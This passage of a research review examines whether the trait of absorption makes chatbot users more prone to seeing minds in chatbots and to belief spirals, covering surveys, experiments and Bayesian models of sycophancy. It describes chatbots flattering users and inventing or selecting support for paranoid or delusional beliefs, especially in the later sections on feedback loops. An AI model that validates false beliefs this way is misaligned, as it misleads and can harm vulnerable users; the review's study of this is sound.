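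*correlation of the pair with the outcome × (standard deviation of the pair ÷ standard deviation of the whole scale)*

The two statements cannot explain all of the replication's 0.35. The pair's standard deviation can be at most 1, when half of the people mark both statements true and the other half mark neither. A realistic figure for the whole scale is 7.5. So even if the pair correlated perfectly with the outcome, it would contribute only 1 ÷ 7.5, or about 0.13. With more plausible values (a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8), it would contribute about 0.06.

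Overlap could explain more of it if more than two of the scale's statements resemble the outcome. Another statement, for example, is about entering a completely different state of being. If ten statements resembled the outcome as closely as I have assumed those two do, they could contribute about 0.2.

The letter's larger complaint is that nobody has established what the scale measures. Over the years, Auke Tellegen himself described absorption as total attention, as a switch from pursuing goals to simply having an experience, and as a loosening of the boundaries of the self. Weisman and Luhrmann partly concede this, since they found no stable set of subscales across their samples. But two clusters of statements kept reappearing. One concerns vivid sensory experience, such as delight in clouds or flames. The other concerns what they call the suspension of reality testing, which means letting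 an experience happen without immediately judging whether it is real. Sensing a presence usually fell into the second cluster, so on their account the disputed statements belong to the trait.

If this division holds up, readily ceasing to ask what is real might put a chatbot user at risk, but there is no obvious reason that loving sunsets would.

### Weak evidence that absorption amplifies anything

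The claim that sycophancy harms absorptive people more has a close parallel in this research. Weisman and Luhrmann expected porous beliefs to have a stronger effect on absorptive people, and the correlations at first appeared to support this. Porosity correlated with spiritual events at .52 among participants who endorsed fewer than a quarter of the absorption statements, and at .65 among those who endorsed more than three quarters.

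However, the interaction was small (0.05 to 0.06), and it generally lost statistical significance when the analysis corrected for the few people who report very many spiritual events. It also did not clearly appear for hallucination-like or paranormal experiences. Weisman and Luhrmann urge caution about the interaction, though they reasonably add that people with extraordinary experiences are bound to look like outliers.

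*Absorption, Mentalizing, and Mysticism* (Coleman, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem. In 269 meditators, absorption predicted mystical experience, and the link was stronger among people who were worse at working out what others think and feel. In 123 students, absorption again predicted mystical experience, but that difference in strength did not reappear. A chatbot study would therefore need a very large sample to detect any difference in sycophancy's effect between more and less absorptive users.

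### Psychotic-like experiences

Hearing God in prayer is very different from having a delusion. Most people who have such experiences find them neither distressing nor disruptive, and only 26% of the American sample reported no spiritual events. Studies of psychotic illness and of psychotic-like experiences (mild or passing delusions or hallucinations in people without such an illness) are more relevant to the harm in question.

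Kállai and colleagues compared patients with healthy volunteers, using the rated version of the absorption scale. The 21 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders averaged 104, against 91 for healthy people, 93 for patients with mood disorders and 81 for patients with anxiety disorders. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of healthy people would score above the average schizophrenia-spectrum patient. Magical ideation (belief in things like telepathy) separated the groups much better, with only about 10% of healthy people expected to score above the average patient. The patients were already ill, which may also have affected their answers.

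Daniel and Mason tried to produce psychotic-like experiences in the laboratory. From 562 students and staff, they selected 24 people who were highly prone to hallucinations and 22 who were not. Each sat alone for 25 minutes in a chamber without light or sound, then completed a 48-item questionnaire about experiences such as perceptual distortions and paranoia. Later, they completed it again to describe how they felt at that point, which provided a baseline. Average scores for the chamber were 11 points above baseline in the hallucination-prone group (54 against 43) and 12 points above it in the other group (30 against 18).

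Daniel and Mason conclude that neither fantasy proneness nor suggestibility predicted the increase. Their data don't quite support this, because the regression predicted people's scores in the chamber, not the change from baseline. Fantasy proneness correlated with those scores at .51 and stopped predicting them only when the analysis controlled for group. The groups already differed greatly in fantasy proneness (14 against 5 out of 25), so with 46 people the analysis could hardly separate its effect from that of group membership. The suggestibility test used misleading questions, so the result is not evidence about response to hypnotic suggestion.

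By contrast, an earlier experiment by Merckelbach and van de Ven found that fantasy proneness was the best predictor of who reported hallucinations while listening to white noise. They suspected that fantasy-prone people were over-reporting. Daniel and Mason doubt this, but their experiment cannot show whether it is true.

Sitting in the dark sharply increased perceptual distortions in both groups but did not significantly increase delusional thinking overall. People can apparently have strange experiences without forming delusional beliefs, at least within half an hour.

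Only one of these studies, on psychedelic drugs, measured absorption before a powerful experience and beliefs afterwards. In *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms following psychedelic use*, Zhou, de Wied and colleagues (2025) surveyed 654 people a week before they planned to take a psychedelic, and 212 of them again four weeks after it. Delusional ideas became less common overall. They increased in about a quarter of those who stayed in the study, but neither absorption nor any other factor the researchers tested predicted which people this would happen to.

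Absorption predicted lingering visual effects such as intensified colours, which almost nobody found distressing. It also seemed to predict an increase in magical ideation, with 6% higher odds for each extra point of absorption. This finding is uncertain because the odds ratio in the results table is 1.01, not 1.06, and its confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The null result for delusional ideas is the closest thing to a direct test of whether absorptive people come out of an intense experience with more delusions. It is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because only about 50 people had any increase, averaging 1.8 points on a 21-item questionnaire, and two thirds of the original sample had dropped out. A drug that acts for hours also differs from a conversation that goes on for weeks.

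There is even less evidence on hypnotic suggestibility. Terhune and Jamieson cite an experiment by Granqvist and colleagues in which suggestibility predicted who sensed a presence, while a weak magnetic field applied to the head did not. But they mention that some researchers treat the absorption scale as a measure of suggestibility, so this may be another finding about absorption.

### Immersion is not belief

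A reader can weep over a character's death without acting as if someone had really died. Weisman and Luhrmann draw on a long tradition of thought about this, including Coleridge's "suspension of disbelief" and the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that readers respond to a fictional world as if it were real, but only within limits. On this view, absorption is a capacity to enter such a world, and having it is little evidence of whether someone can leave.

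Religious people often keep similar limits. A well-known Islamic saying advises believers to trust in God but tie up the camel. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that religious belief is a different attitude from ordinary factual belief, and Luhrmann came to a related view through fieldwork among educated Londoners who practised magic in the 1980s. She writes that they experienced magical power more than they believed in it, and felt it flow through their bodies. An absorptive chatbot user might likewise feel a companion's presence every evening and still know that it is software.

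The distinction is sound, but immersion and belief are related in practice. The Hungarian study found that people who score high on absorption also tend to score high on magical ideation, which consists largely of beliefs. The paranormal questionnaire in the American replication also included items on whether people were convinced that extrasensory perception exists, so the 0.45 in the table partly reflects conviction.

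Luhrmann's magicians studied the tarot and similar lore, practised forming mental images, began to have sensations they could identify as magical force, and gradually became more willing to *behave* as if magic were real. She called this "interpretive drift". It suggests that a person can act on an idea without ever deciding that it is true. Helen, the invented user who writes a ghost story with a chatbot, might ask the ghost some weeks later whether to leave her job, even if she never comes to believe in it.

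### When the imagined partner answers

Unlike a chatbot, a god or a character in a novel does not write replies. Luhrmann found that newcomers to evangelical churches had to learn to recognize some thoughts that felt like their own as God speaking. Absorption may help people experience their own thoughts as someone else's. Chatbot users don't need to do this, because the replies come from outside them, whether or not they are absorptive. Absorption may therefore matter less for feeling answered by a chatbot than studies of prayer suggest.

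The user still has to judge what produced the words. People who are willing to leave that question open in prayer or fiction could be willing to do the same with chatbots, and this is the most plausible way for the religious findings to apply.

Readers' protection seems less likely to carry over intact to chatbot users. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply that it is conscious when the user wonders whether it is real, mention something the user told it yesterday, and continue for as long as the user does. Knowing that the conversation is fiction protects Helen only if she still believes it after the chatbot has repeatedly told her otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess a theory of physics lacks this protection from the start, because both the question and the answer are supposed to be about the real world.

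Porous ideas differ between religious communities, and members learn from each other which ones to take seriously. A person alone with a chatbot also has no congregation that might find an idea odd, and the chatbot's replies fit whatever the user has just written.

Practice may matter as much as temperament. In an earlier experiment, Luhrmann randomly assigned people to either lectures on the gospels or imaginative prayer, and those who practised the prayer had more vivid spiritual experiences. Because the assignment was random, differences in absorption are unlikely to explain the result. If imagined conversation with a chatbot works in a similar way, months of it could make the chatbot feel more real even to someone who started with an average absorption score.

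## Which users attribute a mind to a chatbot

Estimates of how many people see a mind in ChatGPT range from about one in ten to three in four, depending mostly on what researchers ask. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous counts ascribing sentience to a chatbot among the risk factors for harm. Researchers have learned a good deal about how common mind attribution is, but less about who is inclined to it, and almost nothing about whether absorptive people are more inclined to it.

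### Thinking and feeling

Researchers usually measure mind attribution with a method from a survey by Heather Gray and colleagues, who showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked what each could do and feel. The ratings fell along two dimensions. *Agency* is the capacity for things such as planning, memory and self-control, and *experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain, joy and hunger. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gray's participants rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but its experience about as low as a dead person's.

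The psychologist Kara Weisman prefers three dimensions, which *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) lists as body, heart and mind. On either scheme, people credit chatbots with more thinking than feeling. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. People's ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness correlated much more strongly with their ratings of experience than with those of intelligence.

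### Why the estimates differ so much

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 300 people in the United States, reported in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024). Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). Two thirds chose a number above 1. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, overstates this result, which includes everyone who would not rule the possibility out.

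Colombatto and colleagues repeated the question in 2024, and *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports answers to it from 1,736 people in Poland. Anthis and colleagues instead defined sentience for Americans as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, then asked whether ChatGPT is sentient. Ladak and colleagues, who cite that survey, had 975 Americans rate how far various entities, from a rock to an adult human, can feel pain and pleasure. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, compared ratings of ChatGPT with ratings of people, animals and robots.

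| Survey | What people judged | Result for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ***Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*** | Consciousness, 1–100 | 74% above 1 |
| **Colombatto and Fleming** | Consciousness, 1–100 | 67% above 1 |
| **Colombatto and colleagues** | Consciousness, 1–100 | 57% above 1; median 6 |
| **Anthis and colleagues** | Sentience, with a definition | 10% believed it sentient |
| **Ladak and colleagues** | Pain and pleasure | About the same as a rock |
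| **Stone** | Experience | Below everything except robots |

The three highest figures include everyone who moved the slider off 1. In the 2024 survey, half of the participants chose 6 or lower, so some of the 57% barely conceded that ChatGPT might be conscious. A rating of 6 may mean either that ChatGPT is very probably not conscious or that it is very slightly conscious. The figures also include anyone who carelessly clicked just above 1.

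The choice of word also matters, because consciousness need not involve feeling good or bad. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, gives the example of seeing a white wall, which a person can experience without liking or disliking it. Someone might therefore attribute a little consciousness to ChatGPT and still deny that it can suffer. According to Live Science, Colombatto and Fleming cautioned that the public does not understand consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

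Ratings of agency have the same problem. Stone's 529 participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, whereas Ladak's participants rated AI systems only low to moderate on agency. But Ladak's two agency questions were about working towards goals and exercising self-control, and a person can think ChatGPT is very clever while doubting that it has any goals of its own.

The share of Americans who attributed no consciousness at all to ChatGPT rose from 33% to 43% in the 13 months between the first two surveys. Sampling chance would not usually produce a rise that large, but the surveys also differed. The later one included a quiz with advice that the researchers falsely attributed to ChatGPT, and it excluded 82 people who had failed the quiz's attention checks. Both surveys concern chatbots much less capable than today's, so neither figure is a reliable measure of what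 people think now.

These low ratings would make absorption's role hard to study. When most people rate a chatbot's capacity for experience near the bottom of the scale, the ratings vary little, so a survey could easily miss a real link with absorption or any other trait. A few very high ratings could also produce an apparent link by themselves.

### Exposure and friendly conversation

In Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, Colombatto explained that frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, although she had expected them to see it as a tool and attribute less. In the University of Waterloo's announcement of the survey, she took this to show that "a conversation alone" can lead people to see a mind. A survey taken at one moment can't show that, because people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may talk to it more.

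Experiments provide better evidence that exposure has an effect. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) reported four experiments in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, using systems including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read a few examples of a chatbot's replies and others chatted with one. In their own summary, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), the researchers report that people attributed more agency to the chatbots after exposure and, in some cases, more experience. In earlier work by the same team, three prompts and ChatGPT's replies were enough to raise both.

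Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. The researchers think this is because many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would of a search engine, whereas the chosen examples displayed humour and creativity. What people discuss with a chatbot may therefore matter more than how much they talk to it. If absorptive people prefer to write stories with a chatbot, they will see more of its mindlike behaviour. They could then attribute more mind to it even if they react to any given reply just as other people do, which would fit the usage claim without any moderation.

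In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), Ho, Hu and colleagues asked 52 people at a Singapore university to chat with GPT-4o as a friend for about five minutes a day over five days, and to keep a journal for another five days, in random order. Participants rated AI's empathy at 68 out of 100 after the chats and 52 after the journaling. They rated how alive AI seemed at 3.28 on a five-point scale after chatting and 3.00 after journaling. Ratings of how humanlike it seemed did not differ significantly (3.20 after chatting and 2.98 after journaling).

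Ho and colleagues suggest that users may come to regard chatbots as separate living entities without finding them humanlike. Their data provide little support for such a clear distinction, since the two differences (0.28 and 0.22) are almost the same size and only one is statistically significant. The empathy result is much stronger. But participants didn't rate AI before the experiment, so it isn't known how much the chats changed their initial views.

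### Loneliness and the habit of anthropomorphizing

People anthropomorphize when they see human qualities in nonhuman things, for example when they call a car stubborn or the sea angry. Jacobs and colleagues found that people with a strong general tendency to do this also attributed more mind to chatbots. The finding is close to circular, since a chatbot is a nonhuman thing.

*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023) concluded that exposure to the chatbot led people to attribute more of a mind to it, and that this effect was stronger in those who tend to anthropomorphize. *Connect With Me* (Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues, 2021) found no such pattern among 58 people who used Replika, a companion chatbot, for two weeks in 2020. The effect of longer or more intense use on how humanlike Replika seemed was no stronger in people who were prone to anthropomorphize or had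 a strong need to belong. With so few people, though, the study could have detected only a large difference, and the Replika of 2020 was far cruder than current chatbots.

Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports that lonelier people attributed more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and that the link depended on how much previous exposure they had had. A plausible reason is that lonely people want company that can feel and don't particularly need it to be able to plan. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* describes a well-known model in which social disconnection is one of three causes of anthropomorphism, along with difficulty in predicting what a thing will do and humanlike cues in the thing itself.

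A study of absorption would also need to measure loneliness. People who spend their evenings alone reading novels and daydreaming might be both absorptive and lonely, and the loneliness might explain why they see feelings in a chatbot. The distinction also matters for prevention, because loneliness can lift within months, whereas absorption scores are fairly stable. Demographic differences look less important. In the Polish survey, older and better educated people were slightly more sceptical, and people on the political right attributed slightly more consciousness to chatbots.

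People may also react to the same reply in opposite ways. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's emotional expression and self-reflection influenced how conscious it seemed more than its apparent knowledge did. But the same cue made the chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. A reply about feeling lonely between conversations might move one user and seem obviously scripted to another, and an average over all users would hide both reactions.

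### No direct study of absorption

No published study appears to have measured absorption, fantasy proneness or magical ideation and then asked the same people how much mind they think a chatbot has. The same seems true of hypnotic suggestibility, though this is less certain.

The nearest evidence is about robots. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* reports two experiments that included "spiritualism", the researchers' term for a tendency to see a robot as having something in common with other living beings. In the second experiment, spiritualism overlapped so much with a readiness to explain behaviour by mental states that its separate effect on what people attributed to robots weakened. Spiritualism in this sense is also much narrower than being spiritual, and is already close to attributing a mind.

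Treasure (2025), in *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, collected accounts from people who hold spiritual beliefs about AI without showing signs of psychosis. She proposes that such beliefs come more easily to people who think of minds as porous, an attitude that predicted spiritual experience better than absorption did. She also thinks that an algorithm that seems to read people's thoughts in turn makes minds seem more porous. A man she calls William took video recommendations and phone glitches as signs from an autonomous force. When an advertisement for a holiday destination seemed to be another sign, he quit his job to go there, but nothing spiritually significant happened. His case concerns recommendation algorithms rather than chatbots, and Treasure measured no traits, so her hypothesis about porosity is still untested.

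Indirect evidence suggests at most a weak link between absorption and seeing a mind in chatbots. Absorptive people score higher on magical ideation, and *Intention Seekers*, a 2015 study, cites a modest link between anthropomorphizing and belief in conspiracy theories. Absorptive people may therefore anthropomorphize more in general, including with chatbots, but a chain of modest correlations produces a much smaller one. If absorption correlated at .30 with anthropomorphizing, and anthropomorphizing at .30 with mind attribution, this path would contribute a correlation of only .09 (.30 × .30), or less than 1% of shared variance.

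### Two ways in which absorption might matter

Absorption could also have a more direct influence, perhaps by giving people a more vivid sense that somebody is there. While writing her ghost story, Helen might feel the ghost in the room and sense some of that presence in the chatbot that supplies its lines. If so, absorption should predict ratings of experience more than ratings of agency. The link should be strongest after long, vivid conversations and almost absent after a request for a spreadsheet formula.

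This sense of presence might not show up in a survey. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* explains that people can automatically treat a chatbot as having a mind while recognizing that it has none. Helen might rate ChatGPT's consciousness at 1 and still feel guilty about closing the window in the middle of a scene.

The other possibility is that absorptive people are more likely to read a chatbot's reply as a person's speech. A reply that begins "I think" has the form of speech, and a reader who doesn't ask what produced it may assume it came from someone who thinks. The "suspension of reality testing" that Weisman and Luhrmann found among the absorption statements could make this more likely. If so, absorption should predict ratings of agency as well as experience, even after short and dull exchanges, as long as the chatbot writes in the first person.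 The link should weaken when people are reminded how a chatbot generates text. This is the more worrying possibility, because such a reader might treat a chatbot's claim to be conscious as testimony.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would measure absorption weeks in advance, leaving out the statements about sensing presences, and then randomly assign people to replies that are vivid or plain, and first-person or impersonal. If absorption predicted mind attribution mainly among people who received vivid replies, that would favour the first explanation. If it did so mainly among those who received first-person replies, that would favour the second. If the link was negligible in all four groups, absorption would probably have little to do with mind attribution.

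To test whether hypnotic suggestibility matters, researchers would need to vary what people expect. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* reports that people attributed more mental capacities to language models after watching short videos that portrayed the models as companions. But Stone found no effect when news stories described the models in humanlike terms. If phenomenological control plays a part, highly suggestible people should respond more strongly than others to the companion videos, much as highly hypnotisable people did in Martin and colleagues' cube experiment.

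### Why seeing a mind is not a delusion

People who say that ChatGPT is conscious may mean different things. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say this. Several involve no belief, and only two are delusions. The company that sells Replika advertises it as a friend that "cares" but states on its help pages that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a Replika forum may call the chatbot conscious out of loyalty. Others say a chatbot is conscious as part of a game they enjoy, or treat it as conscious as a precaution.

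A sincere belief that a chatbot is conscious can be reasonable. Peters imagines a first-time user who knows little about AI, infers consciousness from humanlike conversation, and gives up the belief after learning more. The belief was mistaken if current chatbots are not conscious, but the user's reality testing works well. The user responded to evidence, which people with delusions fail to do.

Most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, according to Peters, but they have not settled the question. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts do not know the answer, and that consciousness in near-term AI is not obviously impossible. He cites Stanislas Dehaene, who in 2017 argued with two collaborators that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Dehaene is the leading advocate of global workspace theory, which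 holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once.

Other researchers found something resembling such a workspace in a language model. Commenting on that model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) conclude that it approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but that key differences remain, including in its sense of self. A user who thinks a chatbot might be conscious therefore holds a view that some specialists take seriously.

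Attributing agency to a chatbot is even easier to defend. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can often predict ChatGPT's replies by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. Chess players do much the same when they say the computer wants to trade queens, and nobody considers them delusional for it.

Seeing a mind in a chatbot doesn't necessarily go with harm. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 Replika users and 135 non-users. In both groups, people who saw more consciousness in Replika had more positive opinions of it and associated it with greater social benefits. However, the researchers recruited users through a Replika forum on Reddit, which people harmed by the app had probably left, so the survey provides little evidence about rare harms.

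The belief becomes more worrying when it resists all correction and starts to damage someone's life. Peters gives the example of a user who is certain that a companion chatbot loves them, dismisses every explanation from people who "don't understand it like I do", and gets divorced as a result. Experts' uncertainty about AI consciousness doesn't support that belief, or the belief that a chatbot woke up because of one particular user. A survey that recorded only whether people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT would put Peters's user in the same category as Schwitzgebel's cautious reader. Even if absorption predicted who falls into that category, it might not predict delusions.

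## How a user and an agreeable chatbot strengthen a false belief

A user who becomes certain that a chatbot loves them probably didn't start out certain. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's reply and the reply strengthens the belief. Researchers have modeled such loops mathematically, simulated them and looked for them in real conversations. If absorption makes people more susceptible to sycophancy, it should change at least one step of the loop.

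### One turn of the loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, start their simulated conversations with someone whose team went to lunch without them. One turn of such a conversation might go like this:

1. The user tells a chatbot that his colleagues may have left him out on purpose, though he could be overthinking it.
2. The chatbot replies with support for the suspicion. It may select something true, such as a tense meeting he mentioned last week, or invent something, such as a claim that teams usually do this when they want someone to leave.
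3. The user takes the reply as a second opinion and becomes a little more confident.
4. His next message asks why his colleagues are excluding him, and no longer whether they are.

Augustin and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots are more sycophantic when users state a belief with greater certainty and in the first person. The chatbot may therefore agree more as the user becomes more certain.

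### Ten agreements in numbers

An invented example shows how quickly small steps can add up. Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, which is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. If the user gives each of the chatbot's agreements a ratio of 1.5, ten agreements multiply his odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises his probability from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 75% (odds of 3 to 1). With a ratio of 1.2, it rises to only about 25%.

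| Ratio the user gives each agreement | Start | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **1.0** | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **1.2** | 5% | 12% | 25% | 67% |
| **1.5** | 5% | 29% | 75% | 99% |

The correct ratio may well be 1. If a chatbot agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 90% of false ones, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and its agreement is no evidence that a suspicion is true. The user's belief should then stay at 5% however long he talks to it. He calculates correctly but misunderstands how the chatbot produces its replies.

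### Why even an ideal reasoner can spiral

It would be natural to blame delusional spirals on poor reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea by simulating a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The conversation concerns one fact, *H*. In their illustration, *H* = 1 means that vaccines are safe and *H* = 0 means that they are dangerous. The truth is *H* = 1, and the user starts undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

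1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot receives *k* pieces of evidence, *D*, such as the day's headlines. Each piece has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. With probability *π*, the chatbot responds sycophantically: it sends whichever message would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the message is false. Otherwise it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
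4. The user updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

Chandra and colleagues set *k* at 2 and ran each conversation for *T* = 100 rounds. They call a spiral catastrophic if the user's confidence in the falsehood ever reaches 1 − *ε*, which is 99% because they set *ε* at 1%.

With these settings, the user gives every reply a likelihood ratio of (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, as in the invented example. If she starts from even odds, she becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood once the replies that favour it outnumber the others by 12.

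Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of *π*. With an impartial chatbot (*π* = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare and happened only when misleading evidence accumulated by chance. They were significantly more common even at *π* = 0.1, and at *π* = 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. As a rough guide to real chatbots, the researchers cite a 2025 estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for *π*. They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every value of *π* above zero, so false information explains only part of the effect. The rest comes from the way the sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on what the user says.

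The other half of the users at *π* = 1 became certain of the truth. The chatbot amplifies whichever opinion the user starts to favour, and nothing in the model makes it prefer falsehoods.

The ideal reasoner goes wrong because she falsely assumes that the chatbot's replies don't depend on what she has said, so she counts echoes of her own opinion as new evidence. Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic makes her less likely to spiral into a false belief but doesn't fully protect her.

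*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, the chatbot sends examples that would be typical if the user's idea were right, instead of examples typical of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that each user then becomes more and more certain, but users get no closer to the truth on average.

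The two models differ greatly on what happens to someone who starts with only a faint suspicion. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a user who thinks the suspicion is 5% likely to be true voices it in about one message in 20, and a fully sycophantic chatbot endorses the sensible view the rest of the time. Calculating from their settings, her chance of a catastrophic spiral is roughly one in a million. In Batista and Griffiths's model, about 5% of such users would eventually become convinced. Neither figure is a forecast, but the contrast shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the user keeps bringing up. The man in the invented example reaches 75% because he voices his suspicion ten times in a row, although at first he barely believes it.

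Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how robust people can be, but someone who ignores chatbots or loses interest after a few messages may reason less well and still be safer. Their result does show that a spiral requires no special trait in the user, whether absorption or a tendency to delusions. A trait could still change how fast the user's confidence in a false belief grows. Because real conversations end, that speed may determine whether someone becomes dangerously certain.

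### Evidence that influence runs both ways

A sceptic could accept the mathematics and still doubt that chatbots affect real users much. People who are becoming deluded may write increasingly deluded messages, which the chatbot merely echoes.

Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a user and a chatbot influence each other's paranoia by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One played the user, a worker with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45).

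This is weak evidence about people, because both speakers were language models and some chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and present the study as a proof of concept.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined 390,447 messages from real conversations with chatbots. Nineteen people donated their conversations, and most of these donors came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

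The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, and how quickly its influence faded. The half-life is the number of further messages the responding party sends before the influence halves. The last column gives the average effect of all earlier messages combined.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (messages) | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
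| **User on chatbot** | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| **Chatbot on user** | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| **User on own later messages** | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| **Chatbot on own later messages** | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Once a delusion appears in its replies, later replies tend to stay consistent with it, even if the user does little more than continue the conversation.

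When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the data much worse. This counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause delusions. A sleepless night, for example, could affect the user's messages for hours and make the chatbot's replies appear to be the cause. The labelling may also exaggerate the influence, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

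The chatbot seems to have affected some of the 19 users more strongly than others. The effect averaged 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between users. Mehta and colleagues were surprised that this variation was smaller than the variation in users' influence on chatbots (2.39), but it is slightly larger as a share of the average (50% against 42%). Users' traits might explain some of the variation, but 19 people are too few to measure it well, and the researchers did not relate it to any trait.

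### Beliefs that grow as well as harden

In the Bayesian models, the user considers a fixed set of claims, and only her confidence in them changes. Real delusions also become more elaborate. A man who begins by wondering about a missed lunch may end up believing in a plot that involves his landlord and the government.

Augustin and colleagues try to account for this with what they call an "amplification spiral", which combines three features of chatbots:

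- **Linguistic alignment:** the chatbot picks up the user's words and sentence structure.
- **Hyperpersonalized generation:** it produces new material from the user's own ideas and history.
- **Sycophancy:** it validates the user's beliefs and fails to challenge them.

Some evidence supports each feature separately. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted its language to the user mostly at the start, while users gradually came to write more like the chatbot. But nobody has shown that the three features together produce delusions, and Augustin and colleagues call the framework a hypothesis.

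If absorption matters mainly for hyperpersonalized generation, an experiment that varied only how much a chatbot agreed would miss its effect.

### Experiments on people

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a game of guessing the rule behind three numbers. Participants first saw 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, they proposed a rule, rated their confidence in it, and got another example from a chatbot. The actual rule was that all three numbers are even, but an example such as 8, 10, 12 also fits the guess that the numbers rise by two.

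Among participants who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give, only 5.9% found the rule, yet their average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points. All the examples were valid, so the ordinary chatbot misled people only by what it left out. But the game took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake.

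Sycophancy also affects political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, whose designs Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The other two experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics and also used newer models.

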